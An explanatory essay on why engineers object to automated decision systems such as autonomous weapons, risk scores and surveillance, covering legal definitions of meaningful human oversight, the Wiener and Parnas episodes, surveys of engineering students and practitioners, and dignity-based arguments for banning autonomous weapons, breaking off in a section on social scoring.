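# Why engineers object to automated decisions about people, and their demand for human oversight

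## Automated decisions about people and the engineers who object to them

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that an official acts on. Armies, police forces, welfare offices and companies use these systems to help decide whom to attack, detain, investigate or watch, and who gets a benefit. Some engineers and technology students object to building them, or to building them without a person who can overrule the result. Such objections are older than the present technology. A mathematician refused to share his missile research in 1947, and a software engineer resigned from a missile-defence panel in 1985 over a program he thought nobody could ever trust.

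The argument centres on three kinds of system. An autonomous weapon, once activated, uses sensor data such as radar signals or camera images to select and attack targets without further human action, and may kill the people it hits or others nearby. A risk-scoring system uses records about a person, such as past arrests or benefit claims, to calculate a numerical estimate of how likely that person is to do something such as reoffend or commit fraud. An official may detain, investigate or refuse them based on that score. A surveillance system uses camera footage, messages or location data to produce a match or an alert, after which police or other officials may watch, stop or question the person it points to.

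Governments have disagreed about the first of these definitions. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, compared the rival versions in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems* (2023), his written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee. He notes that the US government has used roughly the wording above since 2012, and the International Committee of the Red Cross since 2021. In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent", which seems to cover only machines that do not yet exist. Under that definition, the ministry could truthfully say that it had no autonomous weapons and planned none.

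### Full automation and decision support

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines automated decisions broadly. A decision is fully automated when the system makes it alone, and partially automated when the system contributes to it, even if an officer makes the final decision. The system might estimate the probability of fraud, pick out a face for extra scrutiny or recommend that an officer deny a benefit. Partial automation is often called decision support. The test is whether the software replaces or assists human judgement, so a simple list of rules can meet it as well as a neural network can. A program that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age does not meet it, because the decision requires no judgement. The directive applies to both full and partial automation, but it does not cover the armed forces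 or the tax agency.

UK law limits its main protections to solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The organisation must inform the person of such a decision, hear their side, let them contest the outcome and provide human intervention if they ask for it. An agency can therefore escape these duties by placing an official between the software and the person, but whether it does depends largely on what the official does.

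Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, tries to define meaningful human involvement. Under *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome and enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and must look at the data behind the decision. The review has to happen before each decision takes effect, so occasional spot checks do not qualify. Having designed the system does not qualify either. A personnel manager who examines the clocking-in records before warning a worker about lateness does qualify. An ICO impact assessment published in May 2026 reported evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful involvement inconsistently.

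Looser rules apply where the stakes for the individual can be highest. UK police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, so the human check may come after the harm. Those rules took full effect on 5 February 2026, replacing provisions on *Automated decision-making authorised by law* (2018). The 2025 Act requires even less of the intelligence services. Their process does not count as "entirely automated" if it includes an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision, and the wording does not require anyone to use that opportunity.

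### Approving, monitoring, or neither

Human oversight means that a person, the overseer, can understand, question, override or stop an automated decision system. In its stricter form, the overseer approves each decision. Writers on weapons call this having a human "in the loop", and Enemark calls it "green-light" control. The system starts from a presumption against attack, and no attack happens until an operator decides to go ahead. A caseworker who must sign every refusal of a benefit oversees decisions in the same way.

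In the milder form, a human "on the loop" monitors the system and can intervene. Enemark calls this "red-light" control, in which the attack proceeds within a set time unless the operator stops it. Because doing nothing counts as consent, this oversight is worth little unless the operator has the time and information to object before the system launches the missile or sends the letter.

When no person is involved, the human is "out of the loop". Enemark's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar signal and then crashes into the source. It needs no communication link to an operator. Its makers limited how long and how far it can fly, and its intended targets are radar installations, but it apparently cannot call off an attack if someone walks up to the radar.

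Human Rights Watch, the US Defense Department and the ICO have quite different purposes, but all three class some systems as autonomous or automated even when a human monitors them. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which set out the on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop categories, counted some monitored weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was too limited to matter. The Defense Department's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers weapons that a human supervises, as explained in *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC). The ICO's rejection of spot checks means that lightly monitored civilian systems count as automated too.

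### Why engineers in particular

Anyone may object to an autonomous weapon, but an engineer can also object as a member of a profession. Members of a profession hold specialised knowledge that the public relies on and cannot easily check, and in return they accept duties to the public on top of those they owe an employer. The gap in knowledge is wide in software. Parnas (1985) wrote in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that people who hear of a few software failures may blame inept programmers, when even the most competent programmers in the world cannot avoid such failures. If the public cannot see this for itself, those who can arguably have to speak up.

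A professional code is the set of ethical rules published by an engineering or computing society, such as the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) or the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). These codes bind programmers less tightly than medical codes bind doctors, because in most countries a programmer can work without a licence or membership in any society.

Codes state duties, and ethical theories try to explain where those duties come from. Consequentialists judge an act by its outcomes, so for them much depends on whether the software harms fewer people than the official it replaced. Kantians hold that one must treat every person as an end and never merely as a means, whatever the overall outcome. Virtue ethicists start from character and ask what a just, brave or compassionate person would do. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles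 that nobody, including the person affected, could reasonably reject.

### Wiener, Parnas and the first organised objectors

During the Second World War, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. After the war, a research scientist at an aircraft corporation asked him for a wartime paper to use in a project on controlled missiles. Wiener refused, and published his refusal in the *Atlantic Monthly* as *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, handing over scientific information was no longer necessarily an innocent act, and that spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain. He wrote that guided missiles could serve only to "kill foreign civilians indiscriminately", and that scientists had already seen, with the atomic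 bomb, how their work put unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted with it.

Wiener distrusted the people who would fire the missile, and his objection did not depend on machine error. A missile that could tell soldiers from civilians would have answered some of his complaint, but not removed this distrust. He also admitted that he could prevent little. The paper belonged to the government, the corporation could get it with some effort, and he could protest only "pro forma". He hoped other scientists would read the letter and make up their own minds.

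Computer scientists took longer to object collectively. In 1981 researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory started a mailing list about nuclear war. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of that list and registered as a non-profit organisation in 1983. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces CPSR's first decade through archives and interviews. Members debated from the start whether to argue that military computing was wrong or that it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, favoured the technical argument, and CPSR's early public statements warned that computer failure or human error could start a nuclear war by accident.

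The technical case had gained its main example in March 1983, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for an automatic shield against nuclear missiles. Two years later, the office in charge of it asked David Parnas, a computer scientist with long experience of military software, to join a nine-member advisory panel on the system's computing. The New York Times reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985) that the job paid $1,000 a day. Parnas resigned on 28 June 1985 and enclosed eight short essays explaining why.

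Parnas's argument starts from a difference between software and most other things engineers build. When continuous functions describe a system, a small change in the input produces a correspondingly small change in the output, so an engineer can test some points and rely on mathematics for the rest. Software has too many separate states for anyone to test them all, and because it lacks this continuity, good behaviour in one state is weak evidence about the next. Programmers therefore work by trial and error, releasing a program when the rate at which they find new faults has dropped far enough and then repairing it in use. He recalled that trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

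Missile defence ruled out that method. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before the war in which it had to work. Its programmers would have to make assumptions about warheads and decoys that the enemy could change when it attacked. An attack might disable any part of the network. The fighting would end so quickly that people would have little chance to intervene and no chance to fix the program. Parnas also examined the proposed solutions. The mathematical proofs of correctness he had seen covered programs well under 500 lines long, and a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, which in this case nobody knew how to write. The artificial intelligence programs of the time, built from human experts' rules of thumb, failed in ways no one could predict. He concluded that the builders would have no grounds for confidence in the system, even if they got everything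 right.

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, disagreed with the scientists who called reliable software impossible. In a letter he drafted in July 1985, he complained that they were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against the programme (McCarthy, 1985). In another draft, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he objected that no law of computer science prevents even the most complex programs from being verified. This is a fair reply to the claim of impossibility, but it is less effective against Parnas's argument, which concerned how much trust anyone could justify before the system's first and only use and did not need a theorem. No experiment settled the dispute because, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, the system was never built.

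Parnas's argument about missile defence depends on an untestable environment, an adversary and a lack of time. An autonomous weapon in battle can face all three, but a welfare office can test a risk score on past cases and correct it in use, so the argument is weaker there. Parnas did not mean it as an objection to weapons. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas (1987) told an interviewer that he would not work on nuclear weapons for any country, but that he approved of more precise weapons and might work on weapons again. He had left the panel because he felt that the public was being misled and did not want to take part in that.

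CPSR circulated the essays and in 1987 gave Parnas its Norbert Wiener Award. The pairing was odd in one respect, because Wiener feared what the missile would do when it worked, while Parnas doubted that the shield would work at all. An objection like Parnas's can stop applying when the engineering improves, but it can also apply to other systems. In the later 1980s, CPSR members used the reliability argument against the FBI's plan to upgrade its national crime database, warning about privacy and about people the system would wrongly flag. Finn and DuPont credit this analysis with making the FBI drop the plan, though their source is CPSR's own president. By the time the group dissolved in 2013, the worry about machines had spread from nuclear war to ordinary records.

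Engineers now fall into roughly three groups over such systems. Some would refuse to build certain of them because they think no machine should make some decisions about a person. Others would build them with a human in control, someone who can understand the output, reject it and answer for the consequences. A third group would automate wherever the machine makes fewer errors than the soldier or official it replaces, because they think requiring a human decision in those cases leaves more people wrongly killed, jailed or refused.

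## What engineers and students say they object to

Recent surveys have asked engineers and engineering students whether they have a moral objection to any technology, whether they would mind an army using their work, or whether they ever had doubts about a system they had to build. These questions are too loose to sort people into the three groups. The answers are good evidence of what people object to and how they reason about it, but poor evidence of how many engineers object, because the largest sample is 217 people and every study depended on who chose to answer.

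### Robotics and AI students at Cranfield

For *Embedding ethics up front in AI and robotics*, Oostveen and Eimontaite (2026) surveyed master's students in robotics and applied AI at Cranfield, a British university that teaches only postgraduates. They sent an anonymous online questionnaire to 161 students over three winters, starting in 2023, and 98 answered. Nearly four-fifths were men. About a third came from the UK and a quarter from India, and the average age was 29, partly because some were already working in industry and studying part-time.

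When asked whether they had a moral objection to any technologies or advances in robotics or AI, about 39 of the 98 students (39.8%) said yes, 30.6% said no, and the rest did not know or had no opinion. Because the question covered the whole field, these figures do not show how many students object to automated decisions. Some had in mind chatbots sold as girlfriends, robots that replace workers, or a future superintelligence. Oostveen and Eimontaite describe highly autonomous systems in war, criminal justice and healthcare as the most prominent concern, but they do not count how many students named them.

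The students who objected explained why in a text box. One objected to machines having authority over humans "in war, judgment, [and] punishment". Another objected to any technology that decides "without human intervention" when the result could affect a person's life, socially or economically, for a long time. Having a human review each decision would largely satisfy the second student, whose objection covers a refused benefit as much as a drone strike, but the first may not want machines to hold that authority at all. Others named lethal drones, facial recognition, bulk data collection, the automated sentencing of criminals and predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Some complained that nobody could explain the results such systems give.

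About 82% of the students said they knew the most pressing ethical issues in the technologies that interested them, and 83% said that reflecting on such issues was important to them. Nobody tested what they knew. Awareness also does not necessarily lead to objection, since a student can know the case against autonomous weapons and still reject it.

The students learned about ethics mostly from outside the profession. More than half often read news articles about ethics or discussed it with fellow students, but 41% had never taken an academic course on it. Only 34% had ever read a professional engineering code of ethics, although 79.3% believed they would follow one, so at least 45% of the sample expected to follow a code they had never read. Some saw following a code as part of being a professional. Others feared the consequences of not following one ("I'll get sued otherwise"), and one student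 said that engineers tend to do the "bare minimum" unless the law demands more.

The students also predicted how they would act themselves. If they found an ethical problem in a technology they were developing, 60% said they would definitely speak out and another 31.6% said they probably would. They were much less confident about other people. Only 48.3% thought that practising engineers could realistically be expected to follow their code at all times, and they blamed commercial pressure and hierarchy more than bad character. The students will face those pressures too, and as one of them said, "you never know until you are placed in the situations". The lower figure is therefore probably the better forecast of what they will do.

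Researchers interviewed more than 60 master's students in electrical engineering and computer science at a leading programme in the United States, and described the results in The Conversation's *Are tomorrow’s engineers ready to face AI’s ethical challenges?* Most recognised that AI could be dangerous and worried about privacy. But many seemed unprepared to deal with the social effects of their own work, and some appeared indifferent to the moral dilemmas their careers might bring.

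### Harm, accountability, privacy, dignity and power

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system someone wanted them to work on. They left "ethical" undefined so that people would bring their own concerns. They collected 115 survey responses in the summer of 2022, then interviewed 21 of the respondents. Military uses came up most often, in 17 responses, followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

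These counts can't be read as percentages of the profession. Widder and colleagues recruited through Twitter, programming forums, a developer meetup and chat channels about software ethics, and people with nothing to report had little reason to reply. The researchers say the study cannot show how common any concern is. But it does describe the concerns in detail, and together with the Cranfield answers it allows a rough sorting of the objections.

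Many of the objections are about harm. Five engineers had worked on navigation software for autonomous drones. Others had worked further from combat, on training simulators, logistics software, or a tool that finds errors in aircraft engines. Most of the engineers with military concerns feared that their work would help to injure or kill people, and one worried about "innocent civilians". Some concerns were about less violent harm, as when an engineer realised that a feature of his program would wrongly deny people insurance.

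The students who wanted human intervention or an explanation of the result were concerned about accountability. They objected to decisions that no person has made or can explain, though they could accept that somebody must decide on a prison sentence or a medical treatment.

Privacy objections concern what a system collects, even before the data is used to decide anything. Engineers described an app that recorded customer locations the product didn't need, and a company whose contractors labelled private video from home security cameras. Sometimes the data fed directly into a decision, as when one lender wanted software to scrape applicants' social media profiles to help decide on loans.

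Fewer objections mention dignity by name, but some seem to be about it. Engineers had worked on software that tracked how well shop workers stayed on task, and one asked whether a company could legally time its employees' toilet visits. Another had to build a camera system that sorted shoppers by demographic group for marketing, which he considered racist and sexist in itself. The student who objected to machines having the authority to judge and punish people may also have thought that being condemned by a machine is degrading, even if the verdict is right.

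The last group of objections is about who gains power from the system. An engineer who had worked on software for training US soldiers wondered whether he was contributing to "the ills of imperialism". A foreign government had wanted another engineer to design a platform for gathering intelligence. He also could not think of an acceptable use for facial recognition software, because he expected border posts, airports and police stations to buy it. Wiener had the same worry about missiles in 1947.

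The design changes that would satisfy an engineer depend on what the engineer objects to. Better sensors or data may reduce harm from error, and a human reviewer with real authority may answer the complaint about accountability. Neither does much to satisfy someone who objects to surveillance or to the government that commissions it, because a face-recognition network with a careful overseer still scans everyone who walks past. Human oversight therefore addresses only some of engineers' objections, and a company that grants it should not expect the others to go away.

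### Computer science students looking for work

People's stated objections do not show what they would give up to act on them. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, tried to find out by studying the job search, which they regard as the first serious ethical decision of a computer scientist's career. They surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. To avoid attracting only people with strong views on ethics, they described it as a survey of students' job-search preferences. They asked about sensitive topics only after asking which companies respondents had applied to.

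Respondents ranked what mattered to them in a job, with 1 as the most important. Pay came first with an average rank of 2.31. Professional development, work-life balance and location followed, between 3.26 and 3.47, and then workplace culture at 4.09. Ethical concerns came last of the six named factors, at 5.01, ahead of only the write-in option for "other". The ranking shows that students care more about pay in general, but a student who puts ethics fifth may still refuse to work for one particular company.

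The questions about specific uses of their work are more informative, because each answer specified which jobs the student would rule out. A student with a "slight concern" about military work would not apply to teams that directly supply the military. One with a "concern" would also avoid teams that might supply it indirectly. Only a student with a "strong concern" would rule out the whole company. Abdalla and colleagues asked the same question about four other issues, and the answers below come from final-year students and recent graduates.

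| Use of the student's work | No concern | Slight concern | Concern | Strong concern | Number answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military purposes | 47.5% | 22.5% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 80 |
| Exploitative working conditions | 17.1% | 36.8% | 30.3% | 15.8% | 76 |
| Damage to the environment | 21.3% | 45.3% | 24.0% | 9.3% | 75 |
| Invasion of privacy | 21.9% | 35.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% | 73 |
| Damage to mental health | 26.0% | 34.2% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 73 |

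Abdalla and colleagues emphasise that 48% had no concern about military use and that 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. These figures are correct but leave out the 18 students with a slight concern, who also said they would not join a team that directly supplies the military. Counting them, just over half would avoid some military work, though only ten of the 80 would refuse to apply to any company that does military work. "Military purposes" is also much broader than autonomous weapons, so a student who is happy to write payroll software for an army may still object to a machine that selects targets.

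These students were more concerned about privacy than about military work. Fewer than a quarter had no concern about privacy, and 22% would not apply to any company that invades it. Their education may partly explain the difference. Almost all of them attended universities that require some ethics teaching, but Abdalla and colleagues cite an earlier review of course outlines in which slightly more than half covered privacy and surveillance and none covered military uses. Among the 50 men, 58% had no concern about military work, compared with 30% of the 30 other respondents, though both groups are small.

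Each respondent also picked the statement that best described "most job-seeking CS graduates". For military work, 17% picked one of the two more concerned statements for this group, compared with 30% who picked one for themselves. Abdalla and colleagues conclude that students underestimate how many of their peers share their concern, which may be true but does not follow from these numbers. Nearly half the students had no concern, so someone who knew exactly how common each view was would still have chosen "not a concern" as the typical one, despite knowing that three in ten disagreed. To measure the misperception, the researchers would have had to ask students what percentage of their peers were concerned.

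The students' actions are harder to dispute. Of the final-year students and graduates, 70% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Respondents who had voiced a concern and had also applied to a company with a record on that issue were shown examples of the company's conduct and asked whether this changed anything. Only 55% said clearly that they were now less likely to apply. Some of the others had not contradicted themselves, because the milder answers explicitly allowed for applying to a different team at the same company. The groups are also tiny. Only 12 people were asked whether they had known of a company's military links, and six had not.

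Indifference may be more common among all computer science students than the 48% found in this sample. Abdalla and colleagues contacted departments and professors and posted on university forums, without paying anyone, and people who answer unpaid surveys tend to be more socially engaged than average. On the other hand, some students may keep quiet about their objections. One student who helped with the research asked not to be named in the acknowledgements, for fear that the connection would damage their career.

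### Reasons for having no objection, or for setting it aside

Some of the students think that military work is good. An American respondent wrote that it would be "an honor to serve my country". Others also approved of spying on foreigners, but not on Americans. A Cranfield student was less enthusiastic but said that countries need defence companies for their safety, even though those companies "profit off lethality". People with these views have weighed the ethical question and decided in favour of the work, so more teaching about the risks may not change their minds.

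A second common answer was that the work is too far from the harm. Students said that it would depend on the project, and that selling cloud services to an army was different from developing arms. A person who maintains an email server is indeed less involved than one who writes targeting software. But the engineers in Widder and colleagues' study who built logistics software or checked jet engines were also some distance from the fighting, and their work still worried them.

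Many students said the responsibility lay with managers, legislators or, in the case of mental health, the users themselves, who "need more self control". Others argued that refusing would achieve nothing because the company would hire someone else. Students at Cranfield made the same argument about weapons. This argument depends on how easily companies can replace engineers, which a first-time job applicant is badly placed to judge.

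Students repeatedly brought up money. Canadians tended to describe desperation, and one said they would accept an internship "from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. Americans more often mentioned high salaries and the value of having a famous employer on a CV. About a fifth of those who would not change their plans said that pay and prestige outweighed their concerns, so they were knowingly setting an objection aside.

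Abdalla and colleagues classed the explanations of 18% of respondents as moral disengagement, a term from psychology for the ways people detach their conduct from their own moral standards to avoid feeling guilty. One way is to play down the harm, as a student did by saying that a company collecting data on millions of people could do nothing bad to someone with nothing to hide. The label fits a student who admits that a practice is wrong and then excuses it. It is less clear that it fits a student who doubts that the practice is wrong, and a short comment in a text box often does not show which view the student holds. Abdalla and colleagues accept that low concern about the study's five issues may mean that a student has other ethical priorities.

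A few Cranfield students gave a more general reason, that ethical rules slow down progress. One wrote that a code of ethics "limits the advancement of science", and another that the benefits of a technology can outweigh some of its ethical problems. None of the students quoted in either study made the strongest argument for automating, that machines would make fewer mistakes, so apparently that is not what leads students to take these jobs.

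### Raising a concern at work

Engineers who object then have to persuade their employer. Widder and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on how much of the business the objection called into question. They distinguish between concerns about a bug, a feature, a whole product and the organisation's reason for existing. One engineer noticed a fault in a simulation used for construction crane safety, and an immediate investigation traced it to a data-entry error. Several cranes had recently been in serious accidents, and the company wanted accurate figures as much as he did.

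Engineers met more resistance when they raised concerns about a feature. One engineer's manager wanted an app to show where workers were at all times, though most of them had it on their personal phones. The engineer proposed switching off the tracking whenever a worker left the site. The manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the fix as too much work.

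The case closest to the argument over human oversight involves an engineer at a consulting firm who had to write software that checked whether properties were eligible for certain kinds of insurance. The client wanted the software to round down each property's GPS coordinates, which would have placed some homes on the wrong side of a boundary and denied their owners cover. The engineer, who had himself lost belongings in a flood, suggested adding a third answer, "maybe", for properties so close to the line that rounding could change the result, so that someone could check them further. The software would still have decided every clear case. The client told him that she did not care, and she did not have to give a reason for refusing. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he did not do the work, and he left.

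Engineers who object to a company's whole business may have no change to propose. An interviewee at a payday lender didn't object to his own work, which was preventing fraud, but he thought the company's loans were wrong. He saw no point in telling the founders, because he would have been asking them to close the company. Engineers at an arms manufacturer who think a weapon should not exist are in the same position. Those who only want a human in control of it are asking for a feature, which they are more likely to get if it costs little.

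Some engineers succeeded by giving a different reason from their real one. The man who objected to software for identifying faces persuaded his managers to develop verification instead, which checks only whether two pictures show the same person. He mentioned bias and surveillance, but argued mainly that the team was short of staff and verification was easier. That argument gave the company no reason to keep to verification once it could afford more staff.

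Respondents found it easier to object if they had savings and no dependants, and harder if they had families or medical conditions, because losing the job would hurt them more. Foreign workers in the United States on an H-1B visa may have to leave the country if they lose their job and cannot quickly find another. A director told one interviewee that his contract protected him from being fired, but that his career in the aid sector was "pretty much over". Some people also found it hard to object because confronting a friendly boss felt awkward. Several described anxiety or depression, and one was so upset by what his employer wanted that he vomited in the car park before work.

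Widder and colleagues conclude that teaching engineers to recognise ethical problems is not enough, because the people they interviewed had already recognised such problems but lacked the power to act. The interviews are good evidence of how objections fail, but they cannot show how often this happens, since engineers whose managers quickly fixed the problem have less reason to volunteer for an interview.

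The labour market has probably made things worse since then. The engineers who answered in 2022 had been programming for 17 years on average. One recalled that after the 2008 financial crash, every developer he knew who lost a job found a new one within a week or two, and he thought this security gave them a duty to be difficult about ethics. The students in Abdalla and colleagues' survey instead describe fewer vacancies and employers moving jobs abroad. New employees who are grateful for any job are unlikely to challenge what the company makes.

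For *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) recruited participants differently, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In August 2024 and January 2025, they surveyed 217 people with experience of the software industry, from more than 100 companies. Paying participants reduces the problem of hearing only from those with a grievance. The survey also covered a different range of issues, such as scams, censorship and misinformation, because its list was drawn partly from users' complaints about apps. The researchers found that practitioners often lacked the support they needed to deal with ethical problems.

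They found that women, disabled people and people from racial minorities reported ethical concerns more often and felt more able to do something about them. This complicates the idea that the least secure people are the least able to object, but the two studies can both be right, because a person's sex or race is different from having a precarious visa or little money. The sample also makes it difficult to say which characteristic matters, because its two largest groups, white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones, differ in sex, race and region.

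## The case for refusing: decisions no machine should take

Parnas's objection to missile defence would no longer apply if someone could make the software trustworthy. Engineers who would refuse under any conditions need an objection that still holds when the system works perfectly. Opponents have offered such objections to weapons that choose whom to kill, scores that rate a person's general conduct, and surveillance of whole populations. Philosophers and lawyers have developed the case against the weapons in the most detail, and critics have challenged it the most.

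### The dignity argument

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), who has also worked on robot vision and helped to found a campaign for robot arms control, separates two questions in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. One is whether a machine could apply the laws of war well enough. The other is whether a machine ought to decide to kill anyone at all, and his answer to that is no, however well the machine performs. He does not number his premises, but they come to roughly this:

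1. Killing a person in war is legitimate only if someone has judged, in that particular case, that it is justified.
2. To judge this, one must understand what one is doing, including what it means to take a life, and be able to decide against it.
3. A machine can neither understand nor decide in this sense.
4. Nobody can hand over the duty to judge to something that cannot bear it.

It follows that no machine should start a lethal attack on a person unless a human being has considered and approved it.

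Asaro draws the first two premises from the law. Attackers must tell combatants from civilians, and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. He argues that these rules, unlike those of chess, need interpretation each time. Under Red Cross guidelines, a civilian who joins in the fighting loses protection only if the act is likely to do enough harm, would do it directly, and aims to help one side against the other, so a soldier has to work out what the person is trying to do. Human Rights Watch gives the simpler example of telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter. Proportionality is harder still, because there is no fixed formula for weighing civilian lives against a bridge. The commander partly settles what each is worth by making the decision. A program with a built-in formula would only repeat a judgement that somebody made earlier about other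 cases.

The third premise is the least disputed for present machines. *Robots and Respect* mentions a very strong definition of autonomy, which requires a system to be a moral agent with free will, responsible for its own actions. The argument would not apply to such a machine if one existed. The fourth premise is based on how armies delegate. An officer may delegate a decision to a subordinate, who then becomes responsible for it, while the officer keeps a duty to supervise. Asaro argues that an officer cannot delegate a decision to a weapon, because a weapon is not a responsible agent.

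In 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states at the Human Rights Council to suspend work on autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules. Amanda Sharkey (2018), a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, traces his reasoning in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*. Heyns at first stressed that the weapons lacked common sense and could not understand the intentions behind people's actions. He later argued that armies should not use them without meaningful human control even if they obeyed the law as well as soldiers or better. Without human deliberation, he thought, the choice of target would be arbitrary. The victim would become "an object that has to be destroyed", with no chance of appealing to an enemy's humanity, and the people in whose name the weapon killed would lose the chance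 to make a moral decision.

Kahn (2022) calls Asaro's conclusion "Prohibitionism" and grants that its premises are intuitive. The conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because Asaro accepts that a machine might one day tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, and says the army should then use it to advise the soldier. An engineer who agrees with him could write the recognition software and refuse only to connect it to the trigger.

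Asaro's human decision-maker needs training and information, like the ICO's reviewer, and also time to deliberate. Someone who has to approve a stream of targets on a screen "may be no better than an automaton". Asaro says deliberately designing a system without responsible and accountable agents is itself unethical, which puts a duty on the engineer as well as the army.

### Bombs, landmines and artillery

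A bomb does not understand death either, and few people think this makes it wrong to drop one. Defenders of the argument can reply that it requires a person to deliberate, and that the person who chose the bomb's target did. An autonomous weapon, however, picks its victim after the last human decision. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who activates the weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where.

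The same is true of landmines, since whoever buries one does not know who will step on it. Asaro calls mines "precursors" of autonomous weapons, and anyone who accepts his premises should condemn them too. That conclusion is widely shared, since most states have joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. But the campaign for the treaty argued mainly from the harm mines did to civilians after wars had ended, and hardly at all from a mine's inability to deliberate. Five European countries have recently left the treaty because they fear Russia.

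Artillery is a harder case for the argument. An officer who orders the shelling of a hillside thinks about the hillside, not about each person on it. If legitimate killing requires a judgement about every victim, much of ordinary warfare is illegitimate. If a judgement about the attack as a whole is enough, an officer may also meet that standard when sending a weapon to destroy any tank it finds in one small valley within the next half hour. Asaro wants a human decision about the lives at stake in "each and every use of force", but this requirement does not settle how much a single use of force can cover. His argument is therefore strongest against weapons that search a wide area for a long time, or that target people, and weaker against those that target vehicles in a small area for a short time.

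Another version of the objection is that soldiers often shoot without deliberating. Asaro answers that people make allowances for a frightened soldier, but that these allowances are not the standard. That seems right, but it leaves open whether to prefer a weapon that does not deliberate if it kills fewer civilians, as defenders of automation claim some weapons would.

### Doubts about resting the case on dignity

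Sharkey wants a ban on autonomous weapons but doubts that dignity is the best reason for one. People who appeal to dignity make at least two arguments. One is that those who kill have a duty to deliberate first, and the other is that victims have a right to be able to appeal to somebody's humanity. The second argument would also rule out some attacks by humans, since a soldier asleep in a barracks cannot appeal to the crew of a bomber.

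She reports objections from several critics. Dieter Birnbacher wants to reserve dignity for individuals and a short list of basic rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation. He does not accept that it is humiliating in itself for a machine to choose to kill someone. In his view, living under unpredictable weapons might cause civilians so much dread that it violates their dignity, but remote-controlled missiles and drones can do so too. Pop starts from Kant's idea that human beings have unconditional worth because they can govern themselves, and argues that any force that interferes with this ability violates that worth. Saxton adds that war in general compromises dignity, whenever commanders sacrifice people for military objectives.

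Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons violate human dignity but are not unique in doing so, and that the word "dignity" is useful mainly as a rallying cry. She notes that when researchers threatened to boycott the South Korean university KAIST over a weapons laboratory, its president promised no research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". The promise could rule out all military research, all research that replaces human control with artificial intelligence, or only weapons that break the laws of war. An engineer at KAIST could not have told from it which projects besides autonomous weapons to turn down.

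Sharkey is most convinced by the argument that machines cannot do the job. A person can recognise insurgents burying their dead, or children forced to carry rifles, and she expects robots will not be able to. Better engineering might answer this objection too. Sharkey sees no good reason to expect machines to acquire moral understanding, but a weapon might match soldiers' record without it. Campaigners who want a permanent ban therefore have reason to look for a more durable objection, and *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* proposes one in its subtitle.

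Asaro's argument may lose little without the word "dignity". None of his premises, as set out above, mentions it, and the duty to judge before killing can rest on what is morally required of the people who kill. *Crimes of Dispassion* supports this reading, arguing that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as the people they hit, and that official authorisation and routine make this worse by weakening moral restraint. If so, it matters whether someone deliberated, even when the victim would have died either way.

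Some reasons for refusing autonomous weapons concern peace rather than the individual victim. A government that can attack without risking its own soldiers has less reason to avoid a war. Asaro also fears that these weapons could escalate a conflict that no leader had chosen, and points to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading systems accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points in the Dow Jones share index. Sharkey cites Tamburrini's worry that swarms of such weapons could destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could retaliate, which would make striking first more attractive. Making the weapons more accurate would not remove these dangers and might add to them. These dangers are predictions, though, and the first applies equally to the remotely piloted drones that armies already use.

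### Social scoring

Asaro suggests that similar arguments might apply when machines decide on arrests, deportations, evictions or healthcare. An agency could meet those arguments by having an official make the decision. But the objection to social scoring would remain even if a careful official checked every score.

A social score rates people's behaviour in some parts of life and affects how they are treated in others. China is the usual example, though it has no single national score. Chinese courts publish a list of people who have not complied with a judgment, often an order to pay a debt, and people on the list cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. The city of Rongcheng went further by giving each resident 1,000 points, then adding or deducting points for conduct ranging from charity work to traffic offences.

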